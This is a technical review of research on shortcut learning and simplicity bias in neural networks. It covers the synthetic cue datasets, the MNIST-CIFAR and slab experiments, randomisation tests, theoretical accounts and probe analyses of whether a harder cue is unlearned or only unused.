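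In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained three very different networks (a plain feedforward network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer) on images of simple objects whose colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. The networks' preferences were much the same, and all three strongly preferred colour. The ResNet20 also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

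Scimeca and colleagues use each cue's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest possible description, to explain the order in which networks prefer the cues. They report that their estimates of this complexity correlate well with the networks' preferences.

These findings are compatible if networks with ordinary settings share a preference that unusual settings can remove. A claim such as "colour is easier than shape" is then reasonable shorthand for networks with ordinary settings, but it depends on those settings as well as on the cues.

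### Availability as something the builder sets

Hermann and colleagues generate data in which predictivity and ease can be set separately. Each example starts as two hidden numbers: z_s for the shortcut cue, which is the more available one, and z_c for the core cue. Given a label y of −1 or +1, the two numbers follow a joint normal distribution with means yμ_s and yμ_c, variances of 1, and a within-class correlation of σ.

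The best way to predict the label from either number alone is to use its sign. A cue's predictivity ρ is the probability that this sign matches the label. To get a chosen ρ, the builder sets the cue's mean to μ = √2 · erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1), where erf is the error function. For example, a predictivity of 90% requires a mean of 1.28, and 85% requires 1.04.

The builder then turns each number z into a vector of 100 inputs, α·w·z, where w is a random direction of length 1. The factor α, called the amplification, can represent a stronger signal or one that many inputs repeat. The builder can also pass the vector through a random network with η layers, a step called nesting, which a trained network would in effect have to undo. Finally, the builder adds the two vectors to form the example given to the network being trained.

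Amplifying a cue does not change its predictivity. It also leaves the piece count the same, because a single threshold still separates positive values from negative ones. If amplification changes which cues networks use, then how easy a cue is must depend on more than the shape of the boundary.

Because the cues are correlated, even an ideal classifier may use the shortcut. The baseline is therefore the optimal linear classifier, which linear discriminant analysis finds. It weights the shortcut and the core cue in proportion to μ_s − σμ_c and μ_c − σμ_s, respectively. In the main experiments, σ is 0.6 and the core cue's predictivity is 90%. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core cue's is 0.27 to 0.66. If it is about 78%, the optimal classifier gives the shortcut zero weight, although the shortcut still predicts the label far better than chance.

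Hermann and colleagues measure reliance by testing the classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers. If the classifier agrees with the sign of each cue at least half the time, its reliance is twice the difference between its rate of agreement with the shortcut and its rate of agreement with the core cue. Reliance is +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core cue. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier. In the example with an 85% shortcut, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network that followed both cues equally often would have a bias of about 0.67.

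### Results by architecture

The default network had eight layers of 128 units with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It trained on 3,200 examples. When both cues had a predictivity of 90%, the network relied more on the more amplified one. If the shortcut was amplified enough, the network could rely more on it than on the core cue, even when the core cue was more predictive.

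| Network | Amplification of shortcut relative to core | Shortcut predictivity | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, linear or ReLU | varied | varied | little bias if linear, a clear bias with ReLU |
| Depth 2, width 128; linear, ReLU or tanh | 32 | 90% | more bias with ReLU and tanh than with linear units |
| ReLU, depth and width varied | 64 | 85% | bias grows with depth |
| ResNet18 on images of a circle and a square | 1 to 5 | 90% | bias grows with the circle's relative size |
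| ResNet18 on the same kind of images | 4 | varied | bias remains when the circle is less predictive |

In the image experiments, the circle's colour was the shortcut and the square's colour was the core cue. Amplification was the circle's area in pixels relative to the square's.

Nesting had a similar effect. When both cues had the same amplification, networks preferred the shallowly embedded cue to the deeply nested one. All these experiments used squared-error loss, so the preference for available cues doesn't require cross-entropy.

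The linear networks are a control, because they should have shown the same bias if the amplified cue simply carried more statistical information. They showed little bias, which supports the view that amplification changes how nonlinear networks learn.

### The kernel account

Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. Training a very wide two-layer network is approximately kernel regression, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, in this case the neural tangent kernel. They assume that the examples lie close to their class centres, Aμ and −Aμ. The vector Aμ has coordinates a₁μ₁ and a₂μ₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the amplifications of the two cues.

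For a linear network, the similarity of two inputs is their dot product. Under the assumption, such a network can learn only multiples of one function, the dot product of the input with Aμ. Rescaling a cue in the training data therefore only scales the learned function up or down. Hermann and colleagues conclude that linear networks are unbiased.

For a ReLU network, they replace the exact kernel with a quadratic approximation and find two functions. One is the same linear function, and the other takes equal values at x and −x. Rescaling a cue changes the mixture of the two, so the shape of the prediction changes as well. To find which cue matters more, they take repeated derivatives of the overlap between the old and new predictions with respect to each cue's scale. Up to the eighth derivative, the two cues have the same effect. At the ninth, the difference in sensitivity is

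|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 · (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ · (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / ‖Aμ‖¹⁸.

The network is therefore more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and mean. It would be more sensitive to a shortcut with 85% predictivity than to a core cue with 90% once the shortcut's amplification exceeded about 1.24 times the core cue's.

The derivation supports this trade-off between availability and predictivity less strongly than the experiments do, because it codes the labels as 0 and 1. If the labels are −1 and +1, as in the definition of the synthetic data, the symmetric function's contributions from the two classes cancel. Only the linear function remains, so the ReLU network comes out as unbiased as the linear one.

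"Unbiased" also has a narrower meaning here than in the experiments. In terms of the hidden numbers, the linear network's function is proportional to a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂, which gives the amplified cue more weight.

### Why the digit is easier in MNIST-CIFAR

No piece count exists for the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR, because calculating one would require finding the simplest boundary that reaches the best possible accuracy, and that accuracy is unknown. The count for the digits is 1, since Kirichenko and colleagues describe 0 and 1 as linearly separable. Prediction depth ranks the digits as easier than the photographs, as expected, though the CIFAR-10 figure of 6.8 comes from aeroplanes and cars, whereas MNIST-CIFAR uses cars and trucks.

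The ranking is settled, but the reason for it is unclear because the two halves differ in several ways at once. The digits are nearly white on black, while the contrast between a vehicle and its surroundings varies. Copying the digit into all three colour channels strengthens its signal further, multiplying the Euclidean norm by √3. Handwritten zeros also resemble each other much more than photographs of cars do.

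The two halves of an MNIST-CIFAR image also differ in attainable accuracy. GoogLeNet reached only 95.4% on the photographs alone, whereas the digits allow almost perfect accuracy. A network that relies on the digit may therefore be using the cue that gives it higher accuracy. Noisy LMS-7 rules out this explanation for slab data, because the networks rely on the less predictive cue, but MNIST-CIFAR has no equivalent control.

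To test whether the result depends on the choice of digits and vehicles, Shah and colleagues trained four image networks on each of their two versions with other classes. They measured how well the networks ranked the two classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the photographs left every score at 1.00, while scrambling the digits lowered the scores to between 0.50 and 0.54. The result is therefore not specific to zeros or trucks. But every version pairs digits with photographs, so the two cues still differ in contrast, variety and attainable accuracy.

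Murali and colleagues paired KMNIST characters with photographs and with MNIST digits. The characters and digits are both pale strokes on a dark background, so they have similar contrast and neither has colour. Networks that relied on the KMNIST half when it sat below a photograph classified it with 98.3% accuracy, so its attainable accuracy is also close to that of the digits. With a digit above it instead, accuracy on the KMNIST half alone fell to chance. Networks can therefore prefer the digits without a large gap in contrast or attainable accuracy. The characters may be harder because they vary more within each class or because their shapes are more complex, but this experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

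The same experiments make position an unlikely explanation, since the networks used MNIST digits both in the upper half and in the lower half.

An experimenter could test the effect of contrast directly by dimming the digits in steps, retraining the network each time, and seeing when it begins to use the photographs. If it switched after a modest dimming, contrast would explain much of why the digits are easier to learn. The circle-and-square images come closest to this test, but they vary size rather than brightness.

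A cleaner way to match the accuracies of the two cues is to keep only photographs that separately trained networks classify correctly. The digit would still be perfectly predictive, and if a network ignored the photographs, their ambiguity could not be the reason. Blanking the digit in about 9% of the images would lower its predictivity to 95.4%, but it would also create training errors that the network could fix only by learning or memorising photographs. The Dominoes version in which digits match the label 95% of the time has a similar problem.

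## When networks rely only on the easier cue

Shah and colleagues test which of two fully predictive cues a network uses by randomising one cue so that it no longer predicts the label, while leaving the other unchanged.

### The randomisation test

On MNIST-CIFAR, the test has four steps.

1. Run the trained network on the test images and record its accuracy, AUC and logits. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the score from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect) for how well the logits rank the two classes.
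2. Shuffle the digits across the images, so that each photograph keeps its label but gets the digit of a randomly chosen image.
3. Record the same three measures on the shuffled images.
4. Put the digits back, shuffle the photographs instead, and record the measures again.

Shuffling the digits gives about half of the images a digit from the wrong class, so the digit no longer predicts the label. Each image still contains an ordinary MNIST digit. This is an advantage over blanking out half of the image, because a network may respond oddly to black rectangles if none appeared in its training data.

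On slab data, the experimenter shuffles the hard cues, which are the 49 slab coordinates, across examples as a block. Each example then gets all 49 from one other example, and half the time they all contradict its linear coordinate.

A network that relies exclusively on the easy cue shows the following pattern.

| Shuffled cue | Accuracy | AUC | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.5 | randomly redistributed between the classes |
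| Hard | unchanged | unchanged | essentially unchanged |

Suppose again that the digit contributes +10 or −10 to the logit and the vehicle +1 or −1. Shuffling the photographs changes some logits from 11 to 9 and some from −11 to −9. Accuracy and AUC stay perfect, so of the three measures, only the logits show that the network responds to vehicles.

Shuffling the digits gives positive images a logit of 11 or −9 and negative images a logit of 9 or −11. Accuracy falls to 50%, as it would if the network ignored vehicles. But a positive image has a higher logit than a negative one in three of the four possible combinations, so the AUC stays well above 0.5. Shuffling the easy cue can thus reveal a weak response to the hard cue in the AUC, although the response is harder to detect when the digit's contribution varies a lot from image to image.

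### Results with two perfect cues

Shah and colleagues found the pattern of exclusive reliance on every dataset in which both cues predict the label.

| Training data | Networks | AUC, easy cue shuffled | AUC, hard cues shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49 to 0.50 | 1.00 |
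| LMS-5 with 249 slab coordinates | fully connected, 2,000 units | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) with 249 7-slab coordinates | fully connected, 2,000 units | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| LMS-7 with one slab coordinate | fully connected, 100 units | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 1.00 |

Networks ignored the harder cue whether it was a single slab coordinate or 249 slab coordinates that all agreed with each other. In MS-(5,7), however, they relied on a 5-slab coordinate, the kind they ignored in LMS-5.

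The image networks scored up to 0.53, so they may respond slightly to the photographs. But when the experimenters shuffled the photographs, the logits for the positive class overlapped almost completely with the original ones, so any response must be very small.

The result also held under many changes to the training procedure. When the easy cue was shuffled, the AUC stayed between 0.495 and 0.502 on LMS-7 and MS-(5,7) across four activation functions and three optimisers (plain stochastic gradient descent, Adam and RMSProp). Neither dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, nor a penalty on large weights made networks use the slabs. Multiplying the random initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 also had no effect.

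A second kind of evidence comes from universal adversarial perturbations. Each is a single small change that makes a network misclassify most examples when added to all of them. If a network relies on one cue, the most efficient attack should target that cue. In the perturbations that Shah and colleagues computed, 99.6% of the change was to the linear coordinate in LMS-5, 99.9% to the 5-slab coordinate in MS-(5,7), and 99.3% to the digit in MNIST-CIFAR.

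Training stopped after 500 passes through the data or as soon as the training loss fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the correct label on a typical example. The results therefore describe networks soon after they have fitted the data, and don't rule out that networks would start to use the hard cue after much longer training.

### Deleting the easy cue

A network might ignore the slabs because it can't learn them. To check this, Shah and colleagues removed the easy cue from the slab data and trained the same kinds of network on the same number of examples. The networks then learned the hard cues and reached 100% accuracy.

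Demonstrating suppression requires this comparison. The networks were large enough and had enough data to learn the slabs, but they did not come to rely on them when an easier cue was present. There is slightly less evidence for MNIST-CIFAR, because the paper reports accuracy on photographs alone only for GoogLeNet (95.4%), not for the other three image networks.

The control doesn't show why the easy cue has this effect, because deleting the cue changes several things at once. The training error stays high until the network learns the slabs, so the gradient can't fade early. The hidden units no longer carry a linear signal, so they are all available for learning the slabs. The simplest rule that fits the data is now a slab rule. Gradient starvation, competition for units and a preference for simple rules all predict that the network will learn the slabs once the linear coordinate is gone.

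Another experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that a fading gradient does not fully explain this reliance on the easier cue. They trained a network on 7-slab coordinates alone until it classified perfectly, mixed its weights with those of a random network in varying proportions, and trained each mixture on LMS-7. If the slab network supplied less than half of the mixture, the trained network relied only on the linear coordinate. If it supplied more, the trained network still relied on the slabs, but considerably less than before.

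Even the unmixed slab network began to use the linear coordinate as well. Networks can therefore lose some of their reliance on a hard cue they have already learned. A fading gradient alone would leave existing slab weights unchanged, though it could explain why a network never learns the slabs.

### When the easy cue is less predictive

On noisy LMS-7, where the linear coordinate is only 95% predictive, Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units on 40,000 examples. Test accuracy was 94.0% to 94.9%. It stayed almost the same (94.1% to 94.6%) when they shuffled the slabs and fell to chance when they shuffled the linear coordinate.

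The researchers also looked for better training settings. For each network, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights), and kept the one with the best accuracy on separate validation data. The figures above are for these best settings. One of the 180 combinations had let the networks learn the slabs almost perfectly when the linear coordinate was absent. The paper acknowledges that some other variant of gradient descent might still work.

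Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, much higher than test accuracy. A rule based only on the linear coordinate would get about 95%, since it does no better than chance on the 4,000 ambiguous examples. The networks must therefore have memorised most of these examples, presumably by using the slab coordinates in a way that did not generalise to new data. Stronger weight decay prevented the memorisation, but accuracy then settled at 95% on both training and test data, so the networks still did not learn to classify by the slabs.

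This result is the best evidence that networks can rely on an easier cue even when a harder one is more predictive, but the control doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. The networks could fit 36,000 examples with the linear coordinate, so only the 4,000 ambiguous examples provided a strong training signal for the slabs. The removal control used all 40,000. If 4,000 examples are too few to learn a 7-slab rule in 50 dimensions, the networks would have failed even if the easy cue had no special effect. Training on 4,000 examples with only slab coordinates would test this.

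On the compression account, the amount of data also matters. The linear rule needs about one extra bit for each ambiguous example, or 4,000 bits in total. A network that compressed ideally would add a slab rule if it could encode that rule in fewer than 4,000 bits. With ten times as much data, the threshold would be 40,000 bits. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on a variant of Coloured MNIST do move from a simple cue to a more complex and more predictive one as the training set grows.

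The kind of network may matter too. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) builds cues from strings of zeros and ones, where the cue is whether a hidden half of the string contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings make the cue harder to learn, and random label errors make it less predictive. Fully connected networks became much better at learning very complex cues with more data. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, coped better with label errors but struggled with complex cues, even when the cues were highly predictive and data was plentiful.

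The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because Paren's transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different learning rates and regularisation. But it is another reason not to treat the outcome on 40,000 slab examples as a fixed property of neural networks.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

Shah and colleagues also tested two standard ways of making classifiers more reliable. One was ensembling, which combines the predictions of several independently trained networks and helps if they make different mistakes. On MS-5, where all the cues are equally easy, individual networks trained on little data were about 75% accurate. Combining five of them raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and combining ten raised it by about 20, because the networks relied on different coordinates.

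For noisy LMS-7, the experimenters increased the noise until the linear coordinate predicted the label only 75% of the time. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy because every member relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples.

Adversarial training exposes a network to the most damaging small changes to each example so that it learns to withstand them. One dataset had ten 5-slab coordinates with narrow gaps between the bands and ten 7-slab coordinates with wider gaps. A classifier using only the 5-slabs can withstand changes of up to 0.30, while one using all twenty coordinates can withstand changes of up to about 0.62. Networks with 1,000 units per layer learned to withstand changes of up to 0.25 using only the 5-slabs. Withstanding changes of 0.30 or more would have required the 7-slabs, and networks trained on changes that large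 did no better than chance.

This shows that adversarial training did not help, but for different reasons below and above 0.30. Below 0.30, the networks did not need the hard cues. Above it, they learned nothing useful, which Shah and colleagues attribute to difficulties with optimisation. No network in either range succeeded at a task that required the hard cues while still ignoring them.

On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from nearly zero to at least 98%, but the paper reports that the networks still ignored the photographs. Its results table lists accuracies of about 50% under a heading for shuffled photographs, which would mean the networks relied on them. The heading is probably wrong and should refer to shuffled digits, because shuffling the photographs had no effect on ordinarily trained networks in the paper's other experiments.

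The attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, this could hide much of the difference between small images of a car and a truck, but not the difference between the digits 0 and 1. Relying on the digit would then be a sensible response to the training.

Other methods may do better. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that networks use the photographs when a spectral method selects which features to treat as most important.

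### A theorem for LSN data

The theorem that Shah and colleagues prove for LSN, with d coordinates in total, concerns a network with one hidden layer of k ReLU units that computes

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ · x).

The output weights vⱼ are fixed at +1/√k or −1/√k, and training changes only the hidden weights wⱼ, which start at small random values. Training uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero when an example is classified correctly with a logit of size 1 or more. It takes a constant number of large steps, about 4/η for step size η, each with a fresh batch of examples. The total number of examples must be at least of order d².

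With high probability, the weights of every hidden unit then have the following sizes, where c is a constant and O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of".

| Coordinates | Size of the weights after training |
|---|---|
| Linear | (2/√k)(1 − c/√log d) + O(1/(√(dk) log d)) |
| 3-slab | O(1/(√(dk) log d)) |
| All noise coordinates together | O(1/(√k log d)) |

The linear weight is therefore roughly √d times the slab weight. Half of the units respond to positive values of the linear coordinate and half to negative ones. With weights of about 2/√k, their combined output is close to the correct label, +1 or −1. The slab weight barely moves from its starting value because the gradient contributions from the two outer slabs nearly cancel. The bound on the noise weights, spread over d − 2 coordinates, is about the same per coordinate as the bound on the slab weight, so the theorem does not show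 that the network gives the perfectly predictive slab coordinate any more weight than pure noise.

The theorem covers only early training, when every example's logit is still below 1 in the correct direction and the hinge loss is therefore positive on all examples. Its loss and network depth also differ from those in the image experiments.

Its most serious limitation is that the proof needs far more dimensions than the 50 used in the experiments. It requires d to be at least exp((8c′/η)²), where c′ is another constant. When the NeurIPS conference accepted the paper by Shah and colleagues, the reviewer who wrote the meta-review (a summary of the reviews) calculated that even with an unrealistically large step size of η = 1 and a constant of c′ = 10, d would have to exceed exp(6400), a number with 2,780 digits.

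The published theorem contains this condition only implicitly, as a lower bound on the step size. The theorem is best read as explaining how exclusive reliance can arise. Evidence that it does arise at realistic sizes has to come from the experiments.

### What the reviewers disputed

The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Shah and colleagues mostly accepted its experiments but objected to its conclusions. One wrote that people can always construct a dataset on which an algorithm biased towards simplicity will fail, so such a failure is unsurprising unless the dataset is realistic. The meta-reviewer made the same point about biases in general and added that the paper had no evidence of harm on natural images, where it is unclear what counts as a feature.

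The authors replied that their datasets differed from the worst-case constructions used in such arguments. They had modelled the slab data on findings that networks trained on real data pick up superficial statistical patterns and miss more meaningful ones. They also agreed to state that their results hold for the datasets in the paper. The reviewer who had raised the objection increased the score by one point but did not find the argument for realism decisive. Another reviewer lowered the score by one point because the reply had not adequately addressed the overclaiming.

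The objection succeeds against the claim that simplicity bias generally harms accuracy, because that claim needs evidence from the kinds of data used in practice. It is weaker against the claim that suppression exists, since one well-controlled example is enough to show that. The dataset's design also did not fix the size of the effect. A network trained on LMS-5 could have relied on the linear coordinate for most of its logit and on the slabs for the rest, and the randomisation test would have detected this.

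One reviewer asked whether MNIST digits are really simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs. The authors answered that a linear classifier reaches 99.9% accuracy on the digits but only 68.9% on the photographs, a measure that doesn't depend on which cue a network relies on. The meta-reviewer asked what happens with only two cues. The published paper includes that case, and the result is the same as with 50 cues.

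A third reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper suggested that the cross-entropy loss might cause the bias, since an earlier study had found that networks trained with a modified loss learned more than the simplest solution. Shah and colleagues said they would test such a loss, but the published paper's section on remedies covers only ensembles and adversarial training. This is a pity, because changing the loss is one of the more direct ways to test for gradient starvation.

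### When the easy cue fixes only a coarse group

In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit is enough to determine the label. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) instead uses four labels (car, cat, dog and truck), which the photograph always determines. In training, every car and cat appears with a digit 1, and every dog and truck with a digit 2, so the digit narrows the label to two possibilities and only the photograph can decide between them. The digit is an extra channel of the image, so it overlaps the photograph instead of sitting above it as in MNIST-CIFAR.

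The test images include all combinations of digits and photographs. When the digit was 1, the network predicted "car" or "cat" 99.73% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. Within that group, it labelled 99.00% of the dogs as cats and most of the trucks as cars. The network behaved like a decision tree that splits on the digit first, then uses the photograph to choose between the two remaining labels.

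Du also reversed the roles of the two cues, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph gave only the coarse group. Two more datasets used digits in place of the photographs and a much simpler cue, a black square with one white corner, in place of the digits. The hierarchy score in the table measures how consistently the network uses the hard cue to choose between the labels that the easy cue allows, where 0% is chance.

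| Easy cue | Hard cue | Cue that determines the label | Hierarchy score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| digit | photograph | photograph | 93.65% | 49.35% |
| digit | photograph | digit | 0.93% | 99.24% |
| white corner | digit | digit | 78.05% | 49.96% |
| white corner | digit | white corner | 0.00% | 100.00% |

A decision tree of this kind would produce accuracies near 50%, because half of the test images have an easy cue that rules out the correct label. When the easy cue determined the label, the networks ignored the hard one, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. A ten-layer fully connected network gave similar results, and a dataset with all three cues produced a hierarchy, with the corner first, then the digit, then the photograph.

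Networks therefore do not always rely only on the easy cue, even when it is very informative. They can use a harder cue where the easy one does not determine the label. This seems to conflict with the results on noisy LMS-7, where networks ignored the slabs even though the linear coordinate also left some labels undetermined.

Du's dataset and noisy LMS-7 differ in how much error remains when a network has learned only the easier cue. In Du's dataset, a network that has learned only the digits gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on every training image, so the slope of the loss is always 0.5. In noisy LMS-7, the slope is 0.5 only on the ambiguous tenth of the examples, so it averages 0.05.

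The photographs in Du's dataset also pose an easier task than those in MNIST-CIFAR. Each digit leaves one vehicle and one animal to choose from, so the network only has to tell vehicles from animals, never a car from a truck. The results are thus compatible with suppression of finer distinctions such as this.

Retraining the last layer on images with all combinations of cues raised the accuracy of Du's network from 49.24% to 68.12%, while a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.75%.

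## Whether the harder cue is unlearned or only unused

Retraining the last layer of Du's network closed about half of the gap between it and a network trained on the photographs alone. Du's network therefore contained some information about the photographs that it was not using, and it probably lacked the rest. The randomisation test cannot distinguish unused information from missing information because it measures only the network's output.

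### Four states behind the same output

If a network trained on MNIST-CIFAR gives the same output whichever vehicle the photograph shows, the vehicle cue could be in any of four states.

The harder cue, here the difference between cars and trucks, may be unlearned, meaning that nothing in the representation separates the two. It may be inherited, meaning that the representation separates them only as well as random weights would. It may be outweighed, meaning that training produced features for vehicles but the final layer gives them too little weight to matter. Or it may be lost, meaning that the representation separated them better earlier in training.

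Researchers distinguish an unlearned cue from an unused one with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's representation to predict some property of the input. Last-layer retraining is a linear probe that predicts the label of the original task.

| State of the hard cue | Probe accuracy after training | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | chance | also at chance earlier in training |
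| Inherited | above chance | no better than for a network that never had to learn the cue |
| Outweighed | better than for such a network | output barely responds to the cue |
| Lost | any level | was higher earlier in training |

Mixtures are possible too. A network may have learned half of what the photographs could teach it and give that half too little weight.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) produces two of these states in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Further training suppressed one input feature. When this training could change only the reconstructing half, the AUC for that feature in the output fell from 0.795 to 0.540, although the compressed representation did not change. When it could change the compressing half as well, a probe on the representation also got worse, from 0.904 to 0.777.

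### What to compare a probe with

A probe needs its own training data, in which the digit does not predict the vehicle. If every car comes with a 0, the probe can score perfectly by reading the digit. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) measures this effect in simulated representations that encode a wanted and an unwanted property in separate directions. The probe's sensitivity to the unwanted property was about 0 when the two properties agreed in half of its training examples and about 0.75 when they agreed in 90%.

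Blacking out the digit may not reveal whether the network has learned to classify the photograph. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat an empty upper half as a 1 and go on ignoring the photograph. A probe avoids this problem because it replaces the final layer.

Even on balanced data, accuracy above chance does not show that training taught the network anything about vehicles, because a probe can use the responses of random filters to edges and colours. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on a network trained to design molecules scored 0.586 at predicting drug-likeness, and probes on an untrained copy scored 0.581. The minimum baseline is therefore a probe's accuracy on an untrained network of the same design.

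However, only the trained network in that study could generate good molecules, so training had changed something the probes could not detect. Equal scores therefore do not prove that the network learned nothing from training.

A second baseline is a network trained on the easy half alone. Learning to read digits produces detectors for strokes and outlines, which may also help to recognize clothes or cars. If a network trained on stacked images does no better than this baseline, its score is not evidence that it learned from the lower half.

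### Decoding the lower half of Dominoes

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a fairly small image network, from random weights on each version of Dominoes for 500 passes through the data. They fitted a probe on the validation images, where the digit does not predict the label. Their decoded accuracy is the probe's worst-group accuracy on test images. For the second baseline, transfer accuracy, they trained a network on the digit half alone and fitted the same kind of probe on the full images.

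| Lower half | Transfer accuracy | Decoded accuracy, digit always matches | Decoded accuracy, digit matches in 99% or 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | about 99% | above transfer, close to optimal |
| coat or dress | 92.1% | about the same as transfer | above transfer, close to optimal |
| car or truck | 61.4% | about the same as transfer | above transfer, close to optimal |

"Optimal" here means the accuracy of a network trained and tested on images with the upper half blacked out.

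When the digit matched the label in 95% of the images, the networks had learned the lower half well, and they had done so even at 99%, where only one image in a hundred broke the match. Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on their five-colour ColorMNIST, where probes read the digits with nearly optimal accuracy even from networks whose worst-group accuracy was 0%. This is strong evidence that the networks had learned the harder cue but gave more weight to the easier one.

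When the digit always matched, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets, but the probe results varied. On the 7s and 9s, the probe's error rate was about 1%, compared with 7.5% for the transfer baseline, so the network had learned something specific about the lower digits even though the training task didn't require it. On cars and trucks, the probe did little better than chance.

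The clothing result is the easiest to mistake for evidence that a network learned a cue but did not use it. Decoded accuracy was about 92% for a network that got every minority image wrong, but it was equally high for a network trained only on digits. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that networks "still represent information about the complex core feature" even in these hardest cases. That is true, but for clothing and vehicles their baseline gives no reason to think that the network acquired this information by training on those pictures.

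The transfer baseline's 92% could come from what the network learned about digits or from the random filters it started with. Separating the two would require the untrained baseline as well.

### Enhancement and loss in Trifeature

Hermann and Lampinen used untrained networks as their baseline. They found that networks become sensitive to a cue both by representing it more clearly and by representing other cues less clearly.

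They first probed untrained networks. Their Navon dataset consists of images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, identified either letter with more than 60% accuracy (chance was 4.3%). Accuracy was about 25% for an untrained ResNet-50. On Trifeature, probes decoded colour perfectly from both untrained networks, shape less accurately and texture least accurately.

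Next, they trained the networks to classify one attribute while the others varied independently. Probe accuracy for the trained attribute rose unless it was already perfect. Accuracy for the other attributes fell below its level before training but stayed above chance. A network that began with some information about the small letters therefore lost part of it while learning to classify the large ones.

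Hermann and Lampinen call this decline "suppression," but an attribute can decline merely because the task does not need it, even if no other cue causes the decline.

Their next experiment does show one cue suppressing another. They trained networks on images in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. Afterwards, colour was almost perfectly decodable, but shape was considerably less decodable, and in two AlexNet layers it was less decodable than before training. When shape alone predicted the label, training made it more decodable. Predictive colour therefore reversed the effect of training on shape. Shape had the same effect on texture in one AlexNet layer, and ResNet-50 gave similar results.

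In each pair, the network favoured the attribute that was more decodable before training. This decodability is a useful measure of ease because it requires no training, and it ranks colour above shape, as Scimeca and colleagues also found.

The binary strings gave a clearer case of an unlearned cue. Their harder cue, an exclusive-or, was right 90% of the time. When the easy cue was right 65% of the time, the five-layer network learned it first and then shifted towards the harder one, but at 80% the network relied more on the easy cue, even though it was still less reliable than the exclusive-or.

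Probes could read the hard cue reliably only from networks that used it. Hermann and Lampinen also tried nonlinear probes, with a hidden layer of 64 units and 2,048 training examples, in case linear probes had missed the cue, but these did only slightly better. Yet probes could recover the value of a single input number with about 80% accuracy, even when the cue it belonged to did not predict the label. The networks had kept many of the inputs needed to compute the exclusive-or but had not learned to combine them.

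### Features that fade late in training

Networks may also lose features they learned earlier. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, study how this could happen in a network with one hidden layer, trained from very small initial weights with cross-entropy loss.

At first, every logit is close to zero, so the slope of the loss is about one half on every example. The hidden units therefore hardly affect each other. How quickly a unit with weights v grows depends on

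G(v) = (1/2n) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(v, xᵢ),

where n is the number of training examples, yᵢ is a label of +1 or −1, and φ(v, xᵢ) is the unit's output on example i. G is large in size when the unit's output is strongly related to the label. Units that point in the directions where |G| is greatest grow fastest, and the growth is exponential. By the time these prominent units reach a small size r, the others have reached at most the order of r^(1+κ), where κ is positive. With r = 0.01 and κ = 0.5, for example, the others would be about a tenth as large, ignoring constants.

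The gap can keep widening. For data with four clusters in an exclusive-or pattern, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that, apart from the prominent units, every unit's share of the total weight shrinks to zero. This result relies on an assumption about how a network with only four units converges, which they support with simulations. The total weight grows without limit, so a unit's share can vanish even if the unit itself never shrinks.

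They looked for this effect on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which each digit always appears with the same class of photograph. They divided a ResNet-18's usual starting weights by 32 to match the theory, then trained it for 256 passes over the data. During training, they periodically fitted probes on images that paired digits and photographs at random.

Probe accuracy on the photographs rose quickly and peaked at about 45%, compared with 10% for chance and about 90% for the same network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10. It then fell by 8.1 points (reported uncertainty 0.8) between passes 64 and 256. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the early rise may only reflect that features learned from digits are more useful for photographs than random features. If so, the network's peak accuracy on the hard cue was inherited or transferred, and the network later lost some of it.

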